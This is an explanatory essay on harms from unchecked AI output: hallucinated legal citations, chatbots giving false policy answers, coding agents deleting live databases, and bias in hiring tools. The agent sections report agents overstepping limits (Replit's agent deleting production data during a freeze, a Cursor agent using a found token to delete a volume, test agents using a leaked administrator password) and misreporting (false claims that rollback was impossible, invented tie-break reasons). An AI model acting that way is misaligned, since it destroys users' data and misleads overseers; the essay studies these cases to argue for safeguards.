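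Pfefferkorn identified 129 firms in the 114 cases involving lawyers, including co-counsel and two government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40% were firms of two to 25 lawyers. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 64 cases and the defendant in 35. The remaining cases, such as bankruptcies, did not divide into those two sides.

Pfefferkorn's figures do not establish that lawyers in small firms are more careless, because she did not compare the figures with the share of court work that small firms do. Big firms may also have staff who catch the same mistakes before filing. Her own explanation is that lawyers with heavy caseloads and little support are the most attracted to a fast drafting tool and have the least time to check its output.

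The tool is known in only 34 of the cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw's AI tools in six and LexisNexis's in three, so some of these lawyers had been using products built for legal research. One family-court lawyer was called out in four cases within 30 days. He may have filed all four documents before anyone noticed the first, so the repetition does not necessarily show that he failed to learn.

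### The duty to verify

Lawyers had a duty to check their citations long before language models existed. In US federal courts, this duty comes from Rule 11. A lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, to the best of their belief, formed "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments are warranted by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. An invented decision does not count as existing law. In Baum and Laux's terms, the signature is a gate, because the filing has no effect until somebody signs it.

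The rule does not forbid AI, and Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable tool for assistance. The rule also does not punish every mistake. In the federal circuit that covers New York, a judge who raises the matter without a request from the other side can punish a lawyer only after finding bad faith. An inadequate inquiry may not amount to bad faith, but LoDuca had made no inquiry at all. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who learns that a citation is false and keeps defending it breaks the rule again. Castel wrote that the record would have looked "quite different" if the lawyers had confessed when Avianca first questioned the cases.

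The judge in *Hill v. Workday* (2026) held that a supervising lawyer should at minimum read and understand every pleading and check that its citations are accurate. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that a federal court in Oregon recommended checking citations with a reliable service. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new state court rule that requires filers to verify in their filings that the authorities cited "exist and are accurately cited".

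Software can check whether a cited case exists, provided that it compares names as well as numbers. Several of ChatGPT's page references in *Mata* belonged to real decisions involving other parties, and one invented appeal decision, *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines*, shared its name with a genuine Supreme Court case about something else. Checking whether a real case supports the argument is much harder, because somebody has to read it.

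### A correction that removed the quotation marks

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a 2026 Delaware case, was a dispute over the advancement of legal fees, which is the payment of one side's legal costs while the litigation is still going on. On 22 January the plaintiffs filed a brief signed by Richard Rollo of the Wilmington law firm Richards, Layton & Finger. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, made-up quotations and legal propositions that the cited cases did not support.

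According to the judge's order of 1 July in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), Rollo's side admitted on 28 January that it had used a generative AI tool to revise the brief and had not verified the citations. It blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks around the false statements of law but kept the statements themselves.

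One of them concerned an earlier Delaware decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, which the corrected brief still cited for the idea that people who run a company almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is about using a company's money for personal benefit and does not contain that idea.

Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. Anyone can check a quotation by searching the decision for the words, and software can do it in a second. Without the marks, the sentence becomes a summary, and someone has to read the case to refute it. The defendants' lawyers did read the cases, and wrote to the court again. Rollo's side answered that the authorities were real and supported its arguments. It also complained that the defendants should have raised the errors privately first. Will replied that there was "nothing to negotiate" about false citations.

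She ordered Rollo to explain who had typed the prompts, how the citation check had worked, and whether he had read the decisions himself before filing the correction. She wrote that the duty to make a reasonable inquiry cannot be delegated to a paralegal or "much less" to an AI program.

According to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, it later emerged that Rollo chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. He had used it to help draft and condense arguments. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal and filed the brief without verifying the authorities himself. On 13 November Will ordered him to pay $2,500. She did not order him to take an AI course, because he had already taken several and led training at the firm.

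This lawyer knew about hallucination, and the firm's written policy required an experienced lawyer to review AI output. According to Brinsa, more than 200 employees had completed the firm's training before it filed the brief. Ignorance had been a large part of the trouble in *Mata*, and training is a sensible way to address that. Here three people handled the citations, and the one who signed relied on the other two. Anyone reading *Perconti* would have caught the error when the AI tool produced the sentence, when the two juniors checked the brief, or when the defendants complained.

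Will nevertheless counted the policy and the training as exceptional circumstances and spared the firm, which would otherwise have been jointly responsible. That decision is defensible, since the firm had told its lawyers to do the right thing and one of them had not. But the decision also gives firms a reason to invest in policies and courses that protect them in court, whether or not those make filings more accurate.

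The plaintiffs won the underlying dispute in February despite the false statements. The errors harmed the court and the defendants' lawyers, who had to trace them twice.

### Who pays when nobody checked

Judges differ on how far responsibility extends beyond the person who used the tool. In a 2026 patent case, ip fray reports, one lawyer had used ChatGPT, but all four on the team were fined because none of them had checked the result. The lawyer who used it was fined $5,000, two colleagues $3,000 each, and the local counsel $1,000. A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient with a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute but still accepted responsibility for it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* says the judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules but sanctioned only the other two.

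Courts often require local counsel (a lawyer admitted in the district) to sign what an outside team has written, as LoDuca did for Schwartz. Local counsel who get a finished brief an hour before the deadline can refuse to sign it or sign it largely on trust. Fining them for signing gives local lawyers a reason to demand drafts earlier, but it doesn't help them check a brief that has already arrived late.

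The outcome depends a good deal on how lawyers respond once someone points out the error. In a bankruptcy case described by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, a law firm paid more than $55,000 towards the other parties' legal fees, investigated the responsible lawyer's other filings and adopted a citation-checking policy. The court did not sanction the firm but ordered it to give all its lawyers a copy of the ruling. NWSidebar likewise cites an Oregon case to show that a firm that is frank with the court may avoid sanctions.

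Brinsa describes a federal prosecutor whose filing contained fabricated quotations. He told the court that he had filed a draft by mistake, but didn't mention that the errors came from an AI tool. The Justice Department's own investigators found that he had knowingly violated his duty of candour.

Fines of a few thousand dollars are small compared with that firm's $55,000 in fees, and probably compared with the damage to a lawyer's reputation. It is hard to say whether the fines deter anyone. New cases kept arriving at the same pace through most of 2026, but nobody knows how many there would have been without the fines.

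### Research tools sold to lawyers

Vendors of legal databases offer AI tools that retrieve real decisions before writing, which could reduce fabricated citations. The best-known test of such tools is the Stanford study that coined the term "misgrounded" for citations. According to UNC Law Library, the study found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Pfefferkorn writes that it examined products from LexisNexis and from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, with OpenAI's GPT-4 for comparison.

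Those figures describe products from 2024 and should not be read as current rates. Language models have since improved greatly on tests of factual recall, and a tool built on a newer model may do far better.

The risk of a hallucination in a brief grows with the number of AI answers it relies on. Suppose a lawyer uses ten answers, each with an independent 17% chance of containing a hallucination. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. If the rate per answer fell to 1%, the chance would still be nearly 10%. A lawyer who signs several briefs a month can therefore still have hallucinations to catch, even with a tool that scores very well on a benchmark.

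Retrieval makes another invented case like *Varghese* unlikely. The remaining errors are more like the one about *Perconti*, which the defendants' lawyers could expose only by reading the case.

### Consultants and police

Outside the courts, no opposing lawyer is paid to check every reference, so finding fabrications depends more on luck. In 2025 the Australian government published a review of its automated system for penalising jobseekers. It had paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 for the review. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a book he had never heard of, supposedly by a colleague and on a subject outside her field. The book did not exist. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the review, disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid part of the fee.

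A library catalogue search would have shown that the book did not exist, and a text search of the judgment would have shown that the quotation was not in it. The corrected report named the AI tool but did not explain how the references had passed Deloitte's own review. The department said that the recommendations still stood. That may be right, but it suggests one reason such references go unchecked. Writers and clients have little reason to look up references that the conclusions do not depend on.

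In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police advised on whether supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa in Birmingham, and local officials barred them. The police evidence, which the force had every reason to check, referred to an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs that the error came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026 he wrote to correct this, saying that Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, had produced the error, and he retired within days.

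Either club's list of past fixtures would have shown that the match never happened. The chief inspector of constabulary, who examined the episode for the home secretary, concluded that the force had looked for evidence to support a ban it already favoured. The invented match fitted that case, so it attracted less suspicion than one that undermined it would have. Schwartz had made the same mistake three years earlier, when he asked a chatbot for cases that supported his side and relied on the ones it gave him.

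## Chatbots and agents whose output takes effect unchecked

The output of many AI tools takes effect before anyone reviews it. A customer-service chatbot's reply reaches the customer as soon as the software produces it, and an agent's database command runs as soon as the agent sends it. A court filing, by contrast, goes through at least one person before it takes effect, even if that person only checks the grammar.

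A customer may then act on a wrong answer before anyone can correct it, like the tenant in the letting-agency example. A wrong action can be worse, because once an agent has deleted a file there may be nothing left to correct. An unchecked tool also repeats its mistakes. Roughly,

people misled = questions per day × share answered wrongly × days until someone notices

A chatbot that answers 200 refund questions a day and gets 5% of them wrong misleads 300 people in a month. A company that does not approve each reply has to catch the errors sooner to reduce that number, but it often relies on somebody complaining to find them.

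### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, reduced fares for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had "already travelled" could still claim the lower fare by sending in a form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, which stated that the policy did not cover requests made after the trip.

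*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, records that Moffatt also phoned the airline, and an employee said the reduced fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on timing. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the refund on 17 November and was still exchanging emails with the airline in February. A representative then admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not pay.

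Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that the company was responsible for everything on it. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on another page. Rivers answered that it had not explained why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of the site against another. A third defence, based on contract terms, failed because Air Canada never produced them.

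Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (On the fares and taxes he lists, the damages should have been $670.88. He made two addition mistakes of $10 each, both in the airline's favour.)

The chatbot's false answer may not have been a hallucination, although people often cite the case as an example of one. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it nineteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It may have been an older type that picks from prepared answers. If so, a person wrote the false sentence, and one careful reading before launch would have caught it.

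### A support bot's invented policy

In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that it logged them out whenever they changed computers. One of them wrote to customer support and received an email from an AI bot, signed "Sam". The email, quoted in eWeek, described Cursor as "designed to work with one device per subscription as a core security feature", but the company had no such policy.

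The reply spread on Reddit as official news, and several users announced they were cancelling. According to dev.ua, a Cursor representative posted a correction three hours later. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that a co-founder apologised and said the company was looking into a bug that caused the logouts.

Moffatt could have found the right rule by following a link, but Cursor's users had no page to check that would have shown the policy did not exist. The answer also gave a believable explanation for a real fault, and its signature did not show that it came from a machine. A support employee who read the draft would probably have stopped it, because staff would have heard about a new limit on devices.

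### New York City's business chatbot

New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity in October 2023 to tell business owners about the city's rules. The city promised them "actionable and trusted information", according to Allen of Reuters. In March 2024 two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, reported that the bot had told them in tests that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips and that no rule required notice of schedule changes. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) adds that the bot suggested landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal rent vouchers and failed to give the correct minimum wage. It also said shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids.

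Eric Adams, then mayor, conceded that the bot was "wrong in some areas" and said the city would fix it. Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City's AI chatbot* that the city left it online in the meantime. The city improved some answers, apparently narrowed the range of questions the bot would take, and added warnings not to treat replies as legal advice. A city spokesperson quoted by TechRadar said the site encouraged users to double-check replies against the links provided.

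In effect, the warnings left human review to each shopkeeper. Checking the bot's answers requires finding and reading the relevant law, and an owner who can do that has little need of the bot. A few weeks earlier, Rivers had declined to expect an airline's customers to do this kind of checking.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and listed it among possible budget savings. He put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, nearly two years after the first reports. The reporters' tests show that the bot gave unlawful advice on several basic subjects, but not how often it was wrong or whether any owner acted on its advice.

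### A trial at Alibaba

These cases don't show whether a chatbot does worse than the staff it replaces, who also give wrong answers. The Chinese retailer Alibaba ran an experiment that compares the two more fairly. For 17 days in August 2024, it assigned 302 customer-service workers to a new system in which an AI agent answered some of their chats, while another 345 workers went on answering every chat themselves. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) analysed the results in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, using 680,676 chats from the company's records. One of the five authors works at Alibaba.

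The agent handled only standard problems, which made up less than 10% of all chats, and its replies went straight to the customer. Workers could watch chats and take over, but they could not watch every chat, so software also flagged those that seemed to be going wrong. The trial therefore tested a supervised agent rather than a fully automated one.

The agent made chats shorter. It had little effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within seven days, but customers rated the chats it could handle substantially lower. Workers in the new system gave more attention to the chats they still handled themselves, and these went better. Across all chats, service became faster and quality did not change materially.

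Unchecked replies to routine questions seem to have resolved problems about as well as human replies, but satisfied customers less. People handled most of the chats in the data set, and 43% of all chats led to another contact about the same issue within a week, so human service was not a high standard to match. The ratings are weaker evidence because customers rated only 17% of chats, although the response rate was similar in the two groups.

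Having a worker take over helped much more when the software flagged a problem the agent could not solve than when it flagged an angry customer. Workers usually rescued the chats with unsolved problems and maintained quality, but they sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions in the chats with angry customers. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to timing, since the anger had built up before anyone stepped in. Chats that workers took over earlier, on their own judgement, went better. The pay scheme may also have mattered, because workers earned a quality bonus on the chats that only people could handle but were paid by volume alone for the chats open to the agent.

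None of these measures counts false answers. A customer who believes a false answer does not come back within seven days and may give five stars, so Moffatt's chat would have looked like a success for weeks. Companies often quote their chatbots' resolution rate, the share of chats that close without a person taking over, but it has the same flaw. The rate can be high because the answers were excellent, because customers gave up, or because they have not yet discovered the mistake.

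Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Goldman that the payments firm Klarna had reversed its plan to replace all its human agents after complaints about its chatbot's hallucinations. Shachar doesn't work at Klarna and gave no figures, so his remark is weak evidence about how well the chatbot worked.

### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

A chatbot can only mislead people. An agent can change the systems it works on, and its mistakes have wiped out companies' data.

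Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for software companies. In July 2025 he was nine days into building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want in plain English and an agent writes and runs the code. He had declared a freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing, and by SaaStr's count he gave it eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the warnings only added text to the model's input.

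Then some database queries came back empty, and the agent ran commands that deleted the live records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. It could do this because Replit gave each app one database for both testing and live use, though Lemkin had assumed there were two. There is good reason to let an agent that builds software create and delete test data, but with a single database, that permission also covered the real records.

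The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back because it had destroyed all earlier versions. That was false, and he recovered the data. The false answer could have made the loss permanent, since a user who believed it would have had no reason to attempt a recovery. TechTarget quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs".

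Fortune (2025) and others reported that the agent wrote that it had "panicked". This is poor evidence of the cause, because a language model asked to explain its actions produces a plausible explanation, and this one had just been wrong about something much easier to check.

Masad promised separate databases, better restore functions and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, so the same commands would now ordinarily destroy only test data. In this accident a backup existed, but there was no limit on what the agent could reach and no confirmation step before it deleted anything. SaaStr notes that the planning mode still does not truly enforce a freeze.

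### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent ran into a login credential that did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It searched for a token (a key that lets software give orders to Railway), found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command, which deleted the volume and the live database on it in nine seconds.

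Several safeguards were missing. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it carried full authority over his Railway account. Railway's programming interface carried out the deletion immediately and without confirmation, whereas the same deletion on Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours. Crane says Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, which left him with a three-month-old copy.

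The next morning customers came to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered all the data. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway had extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made by software.

The two companies disagree on some points. Crane, who wrote before the recovery and while consulting lawyers, says Railway offered no tokens with narrower powers. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the process steered people towards the broadest kind. He also says the backups only appeared to be gone. Both writers agree that the token could do far more than its job required and that nothing delayed the command.

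Crane's own rules told the agent not to run destructive commands unless asked. He concluded that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing", and the Replit case supports this. He wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a person typing the volume's name. That would have helped only if the name made clear that the volume was live. The command identified the volume by a string of letters and digits, and the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A busy founder who approves requests all day could easily have made the same guess.

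### Ordinary tasks, and one false alarm

*What Breaks When LLMs Code? (2026)* examined 547 confirmed failures of coding agents and found that the most consequential arose during ordinary tasks rather than misuse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* studied 207 reported incidents and exploits involving files. In 44% the agent overwrote or damaged something, in 39% it deleted something, and in 42% the harm extended beyond the project it was working on. Like other incident counts, these figures don't show how often agents fail.

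An accident from September 2026 has both features. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) ("I broke something") relays a developer's Reddit post, since deleted, about Anthropic's Claude Code. He had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten tasks went well, but in the eleventh, the test area contained 614 folders that were really pointers to his working files. While clearing it out, the agent followed the pointers and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes, along with the version history he would have needed to restore them. Ten successful tasks are limited evidence of reliability, because at 95% confidence they are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26% per task.

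People also blame agents for things they did not do. In October 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a reality show. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and found human error and a failed backup, but no AI involvement.

*The Agent Incident Registry (2026)*, a collection of 487 records, describes agent failures as "system failures", in which the model's behaviour combines with the credentials and access people gave it. A tired employee with the same credentials and no backup could have caused the same harm.

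### Permissions and undo, tested

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much these surroundings matter. They develop a database tool themselves, but they registered their hypotheses in advance and published their records. In one part of the study, a script rather than an AI made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table, on four common database systems. With the minimum backup that each system's makers recommend, Kaya and colleagues could restore every protected record the mistakes destroyed.

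In the other part, agents built on small models received risky requests, such as "Staging looks corrupted. Reset it completely." With standard settings, the rate of permanent loss of protected records ranged from zero in 432 trials on Cassandra to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or removes a table. The gap overstates the danger to original data, because in more than half of all the trials with losses the agent had destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table, and the experimenters had cleared a MySQL log that might have allowed recovery. The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database, with loss rates from 3.0% to 16.8% across models.

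Restricting permissions helped only to a limited extent. The recommended settings mostly stopped agents from removing whole tables, but an agent that updates orders needs permission to change rows, and on most systems the settings also let it delete them. On four of the eight systems tested this way, losses of original records hardly changed. In 24 of 4,032 trials with restricted permissions, an agent found and used an administrator's password that the experimenters had left in a table, mostly after the database had rejected its first attempt. PocketOS's stray token was the same weakness, since narrow permissions protect little if an agent can find credentials that grant broader ones.

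The small models in this study are much weaker than the ones companies pay for, so the loss rates do not apply to those models. The finding about backups should still apply, because a restore works the same way whoever made the mistake, provided the agent cannot reach the backup. At DataTalks.Club, an online course provider, a coding agent deleted the live database and its automatic snapshots in February 2026. The company recovered the data a day later only because Amazon's support staff had another copy.

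Somebody also has to notice the damage in time to undo it. In at least 20% of the trials with damage, the agent left no usable account of what it had done, usually because it ran out of turns before reporting. A 48-hour undo window is therefore most useful when people also get warnings that don't depend on the agent, such as automatic alerts on large deletions.

### Safeguards for answers

Fixed text is a chatbot's closest equivalent to a restricted permission. The model identifies the customer's question, and the software then shows the company's approved paragraph word for word. An employee checks each paragraph once instead of checking every reply. Moffatt would have seen the actual rule. Cursor's bot would have found no paragraph about logouts and would have had to pass the question to a person. The model can still choose the wrong paragraph, and an approved paragraph can go out of date,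 as with the refund page described earlier. Fixed text also suits a refund policy better than the whole of New York's business law, because legal answers often depend on how several rules combine.

The Alibaba trial suggests that handing a customer over to a person works best when the customer's anger is not the trigger. The software can pass on a question that no approved text covers, or one that involves more than a set sum of money, before the customer loses patience. This requires staff who are free to answer and know what the bot has already said.

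A company can often compensate a customer for a chatbot's wrong answer. Air Canada could have honoured its chatbot's promise for about $650 and corrected the text the same day. If a firm decides in advance to honour what its bot says, up to a limit, it can put right most wrong answers about refunds, so the case for checking each of those replies before sending it is weak. The same policy would have helped little in MyCity's case. If a landlord turned away a tenant with a rent voucher on the bot's advice, the tenant was never in the conversation, and the city would not have known whom to compensate.

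## Bias in recruitment tools

Most rejected job applicants do not know that an AI tool was involved. They receive a short email or nothing, and they cannot see their own scores or those of applicants who passed the screening. An employer that waits for complaints will therefore learn little about bias in its screening tool, so someone has to compare the results for whole groups of applicants.

Workday, a US company that sells personnel software, is defending a lawsuit over its screening features. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports that the plaintiffs, citing a Workday witness, say employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting system in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. Those totals cover all applications, whether or not an AI feature scored them.

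### How a screening tool becomes biased

Many scoring tools learn from an employer's records. The developer picks an outcome to predict, called the target, and the software finds the features of past résumés that are associated with it. The ideal target would be how well each applicant did the job, but an employer has no such record for the people it turned down. Recruiters' past decisions are a convenient substitute, but a tool trained to predict those decisions also learns the prejudices behind them.

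If a firm's recruiters have interviewed 40% of qualified men and 20% of equally qualified women, a tool that accurately predicts their decisions will give the women about half the men's chance of an interview. Its developers may not notice the bias, because they test the tool against records of those same decisions and its predictions match.

Hiring software trained on recruiters' past decisions does not always reproduce their biases. In *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (2020), the economist Bo Cowgill argues that the software can learn from recruiters' inconsistency. Inconsistent recruiters sometimes let through a candidate of a kind they usually reject, and that person's later results show what they had been missing. If recruiters are consistently biased, this evidence does not exist, and the software repeats or worsens the pattern. In Cowgill's field experiment on white-collar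 hiring, candidates selected by a machine-learning tool were 14% more likely to pass the interviews and receive an offer.

Even after a developer deletes sex and race from the records, other entries, called proxies, carry some of the same information. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the Workday plaintiffs allege that gaps in employment may reflect a disability, years of experience may stand in for age, and a college may correlate with race. The first plaintiff's résumé names Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men. A model trained without data on race can still score Morehouse graduates lower if past recruiters passed them over. A developer could delete the college as well, but years of experience is harder to leave out because it is a real qualification for many jobs as well as an indication of age.

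Unbalanced data cause a different problem. If 950 of 1,000 past résumés came from men, the software has only 50 women's résumés from which to learn what distinguishes a strong female applicant. Its scores for women will be less accurate, though not necessarily lower. They will be lower if the tool favors applicants who resemble existing staff. The complaint against Workday also alleges this, claiming that its algorithms learn only from a company's current employees. Workday disputes that its tools reproduce bias this way.

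A recruiter can use a general-purpose language model without any hiring records, by pasting in a job description and a pile of résumés. The model has learned associations between names, groups and occupations from ordinary text, and its developers have then trained it further, partly to suppress them. Outsiders cannot tell in advance which influence will be stronger. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) suspect that many smaller companies and public agencies use these models without adapting them, but note that business secrecy makes reliable figures hard to obtain.

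### Amazon's abandoned tool

Amazon developed and later abandoned the best-known biased recruiting tool. In October 2018, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the project, that an Amazon team had begun building software in 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés.

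By 2015 Amazon had realised that its recruitment software's ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which appeared more often on male engineers' résumés. Engineers edited the models to ignore particular terms, but they could not rule out that the software would use other proxies for gender.

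Accounts differ on what Amazon's models learned from. ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory* describes a decade of hiring data that showed a tendency to hire men, while Reuters described résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men. A mostly male applicant pool would not by itself lead a model that predicts hires to penalise the word "women's". If 1,000 men and 100 women had applied and Amazon had hired 10% of each, the word would have been rare on the résumés of the people hired but unrelated to an applicant's chances. Either Amazon's recruiters had hired women at a lower rate, or the models rewarded likeness to earlier applicants, and the public accounts do not establish which.

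No public evidence shows that Amazon's AI recruiting tool kept a particular woman from getting a job, though people often say that it rejected women. Reuters' sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations. Besides showing bias, the software often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, which gave Amazon another reason to stop. The company had disbanded the team by early 2017.

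### The selection-rate ratio

Amazon's engineers could find the bias by looking at which words raised or lowered the score. Outsiders usually have only the results, which they typically summarise with the selection-rate ratio. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio is 0.30/0.50 = 0.6, which is below the US warning level of 0.8.

A low ratio can arise by chance, especially in small samples. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.6. Random selection of 80 people from the same group would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, less than 1% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. If the tool selects 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio is also 0.6, but random selection would produce a gap at least that large about two-thirds of the time.

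The groups may also differ in qualifications. The conditioned version of the ratio, which Kaya and Bogers used on Danish recruitment data, counts only the qualified applicants in each group. In each row below, 100 women and 100 men apply, and the tool selects only qualified applicants.

| Tool | Qualified women selected | Qualified men selected | Ratio, all applicants | Ratio, qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
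| A | 30 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 30 of 36 | 50 of 60 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 50 of 80 | 50 of 50 | 1.0 | 0.63 |

B gives qualified women and men the same chance, while C turns away 30 qualified women and no qualified men. An employer that looked only at the ordinary ratio would investigate A and B and be satisfied with C.

The conditioned ratio is better, but somebody has to decide who counts as qualified. If that label comes from past recruiters' judgements, it can reflect their prejudices, and the ratio will not reveal them. The requirement may also be unnecessary, as when an advertisement asks for ten years' experience for a job that needs three. Employers can also miss a disparity by testing each stage of recruitment but not the whole process. If each of three stages has a ratio of 0.85, every stage passes the 0.8 test, but the overall ratio is about 0.61.

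### Résumé experiments on language models

Researchers can test a model for bias by inventing applicants with the same résumé but different names. Because the qualifications are identical, any consistent difference in how the model rates the applicants must come from the name.

In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan tested how the names on résumés affected three models that measure how closely a résumé matches a job description. Résumés with white-associated names scored higher in 85% of their tests, and those with female-associated names in only 11%. The 85% is a share of tests, so it does not mean the models rejected 85% of Black applicants, or that a white applicant's chances were 85% higher. Newspapers still quote the figure, but the models are several generations old.

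Castleman and colleagues tested nine later models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 186 real job descriptions, they built a résumé that met exactly the stated requirements. They then made a worse version by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and a better one by adding qualifications that the employer merely preferred. They gave each model two résumés at a time, and it could choose one or abstain. Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 96% of pairs where one applicant was plainly better. When the résumés differed by one qualification, GPT-5 chose correctly in 83% to 90% of pairs, depending on which AI had written the résumés, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50% to 59%. Most mistakes were abstentions rather than choices of the worse candidate.

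The bias test used pairs of candidates with identical qualifications, so the right response was to abstain. Race and sex were indicated either by names or explicitly, for instance by an award from a professional association for Black women. When the indication was explicit, the models wrongly preferred a white man to an equally qualified candidate in 14% of cases, compared with an average of 24% for Black men, Black women and white women. Wilson and Caliskan had found the opposite. When the models had to choose, white men again fared worst overall, although GPT-5 showed negligible differences. For one sales job that required German, the gap shrank or reversed.

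The ratio of 14 to 24 is about 0.6, as low as in the example of the 100 women, but those figures come from exact ties. When one applicant was better qualified, the models overrated people of different races and sexes at similar rates, so group membership seems to have worked mainly as a tie-breaker. It could still matter in practice, since an employer with thousands of applicants for one post will have many near-ties. Some models also gave false reasons for how they broke ties, such as "better formatting" when the formatting was alike, and a recruiter who read only the explanation would have had no reason to be suspicious.

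In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) studied a different use, in which a model summarises each applicant for someone else to judge. They wrote 1,073 synthetic résumés, gave each one names associated with eight combinations of race and sex, and collected nearly a million summaries from four smaller models. On average, length varied between groups by less than one word or punctuation mark, and tone by no more than about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The facts in the summaries also stayed largely the same.

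The closing sentence of each summary, which assessed how well the applicant suited the job, was less stable. For a small share of résumés, this sentence differed noticeably when the name changed. When a language model then made simulated hiring decisions from the summaries, changing the name reversed some decisions, in both directions and with no group consistently losing. Under the definitions used here, that is arbitrariness rather than bias. The selection-rate ratio would stay near 1, but some applicants would still be rejected because of their names.

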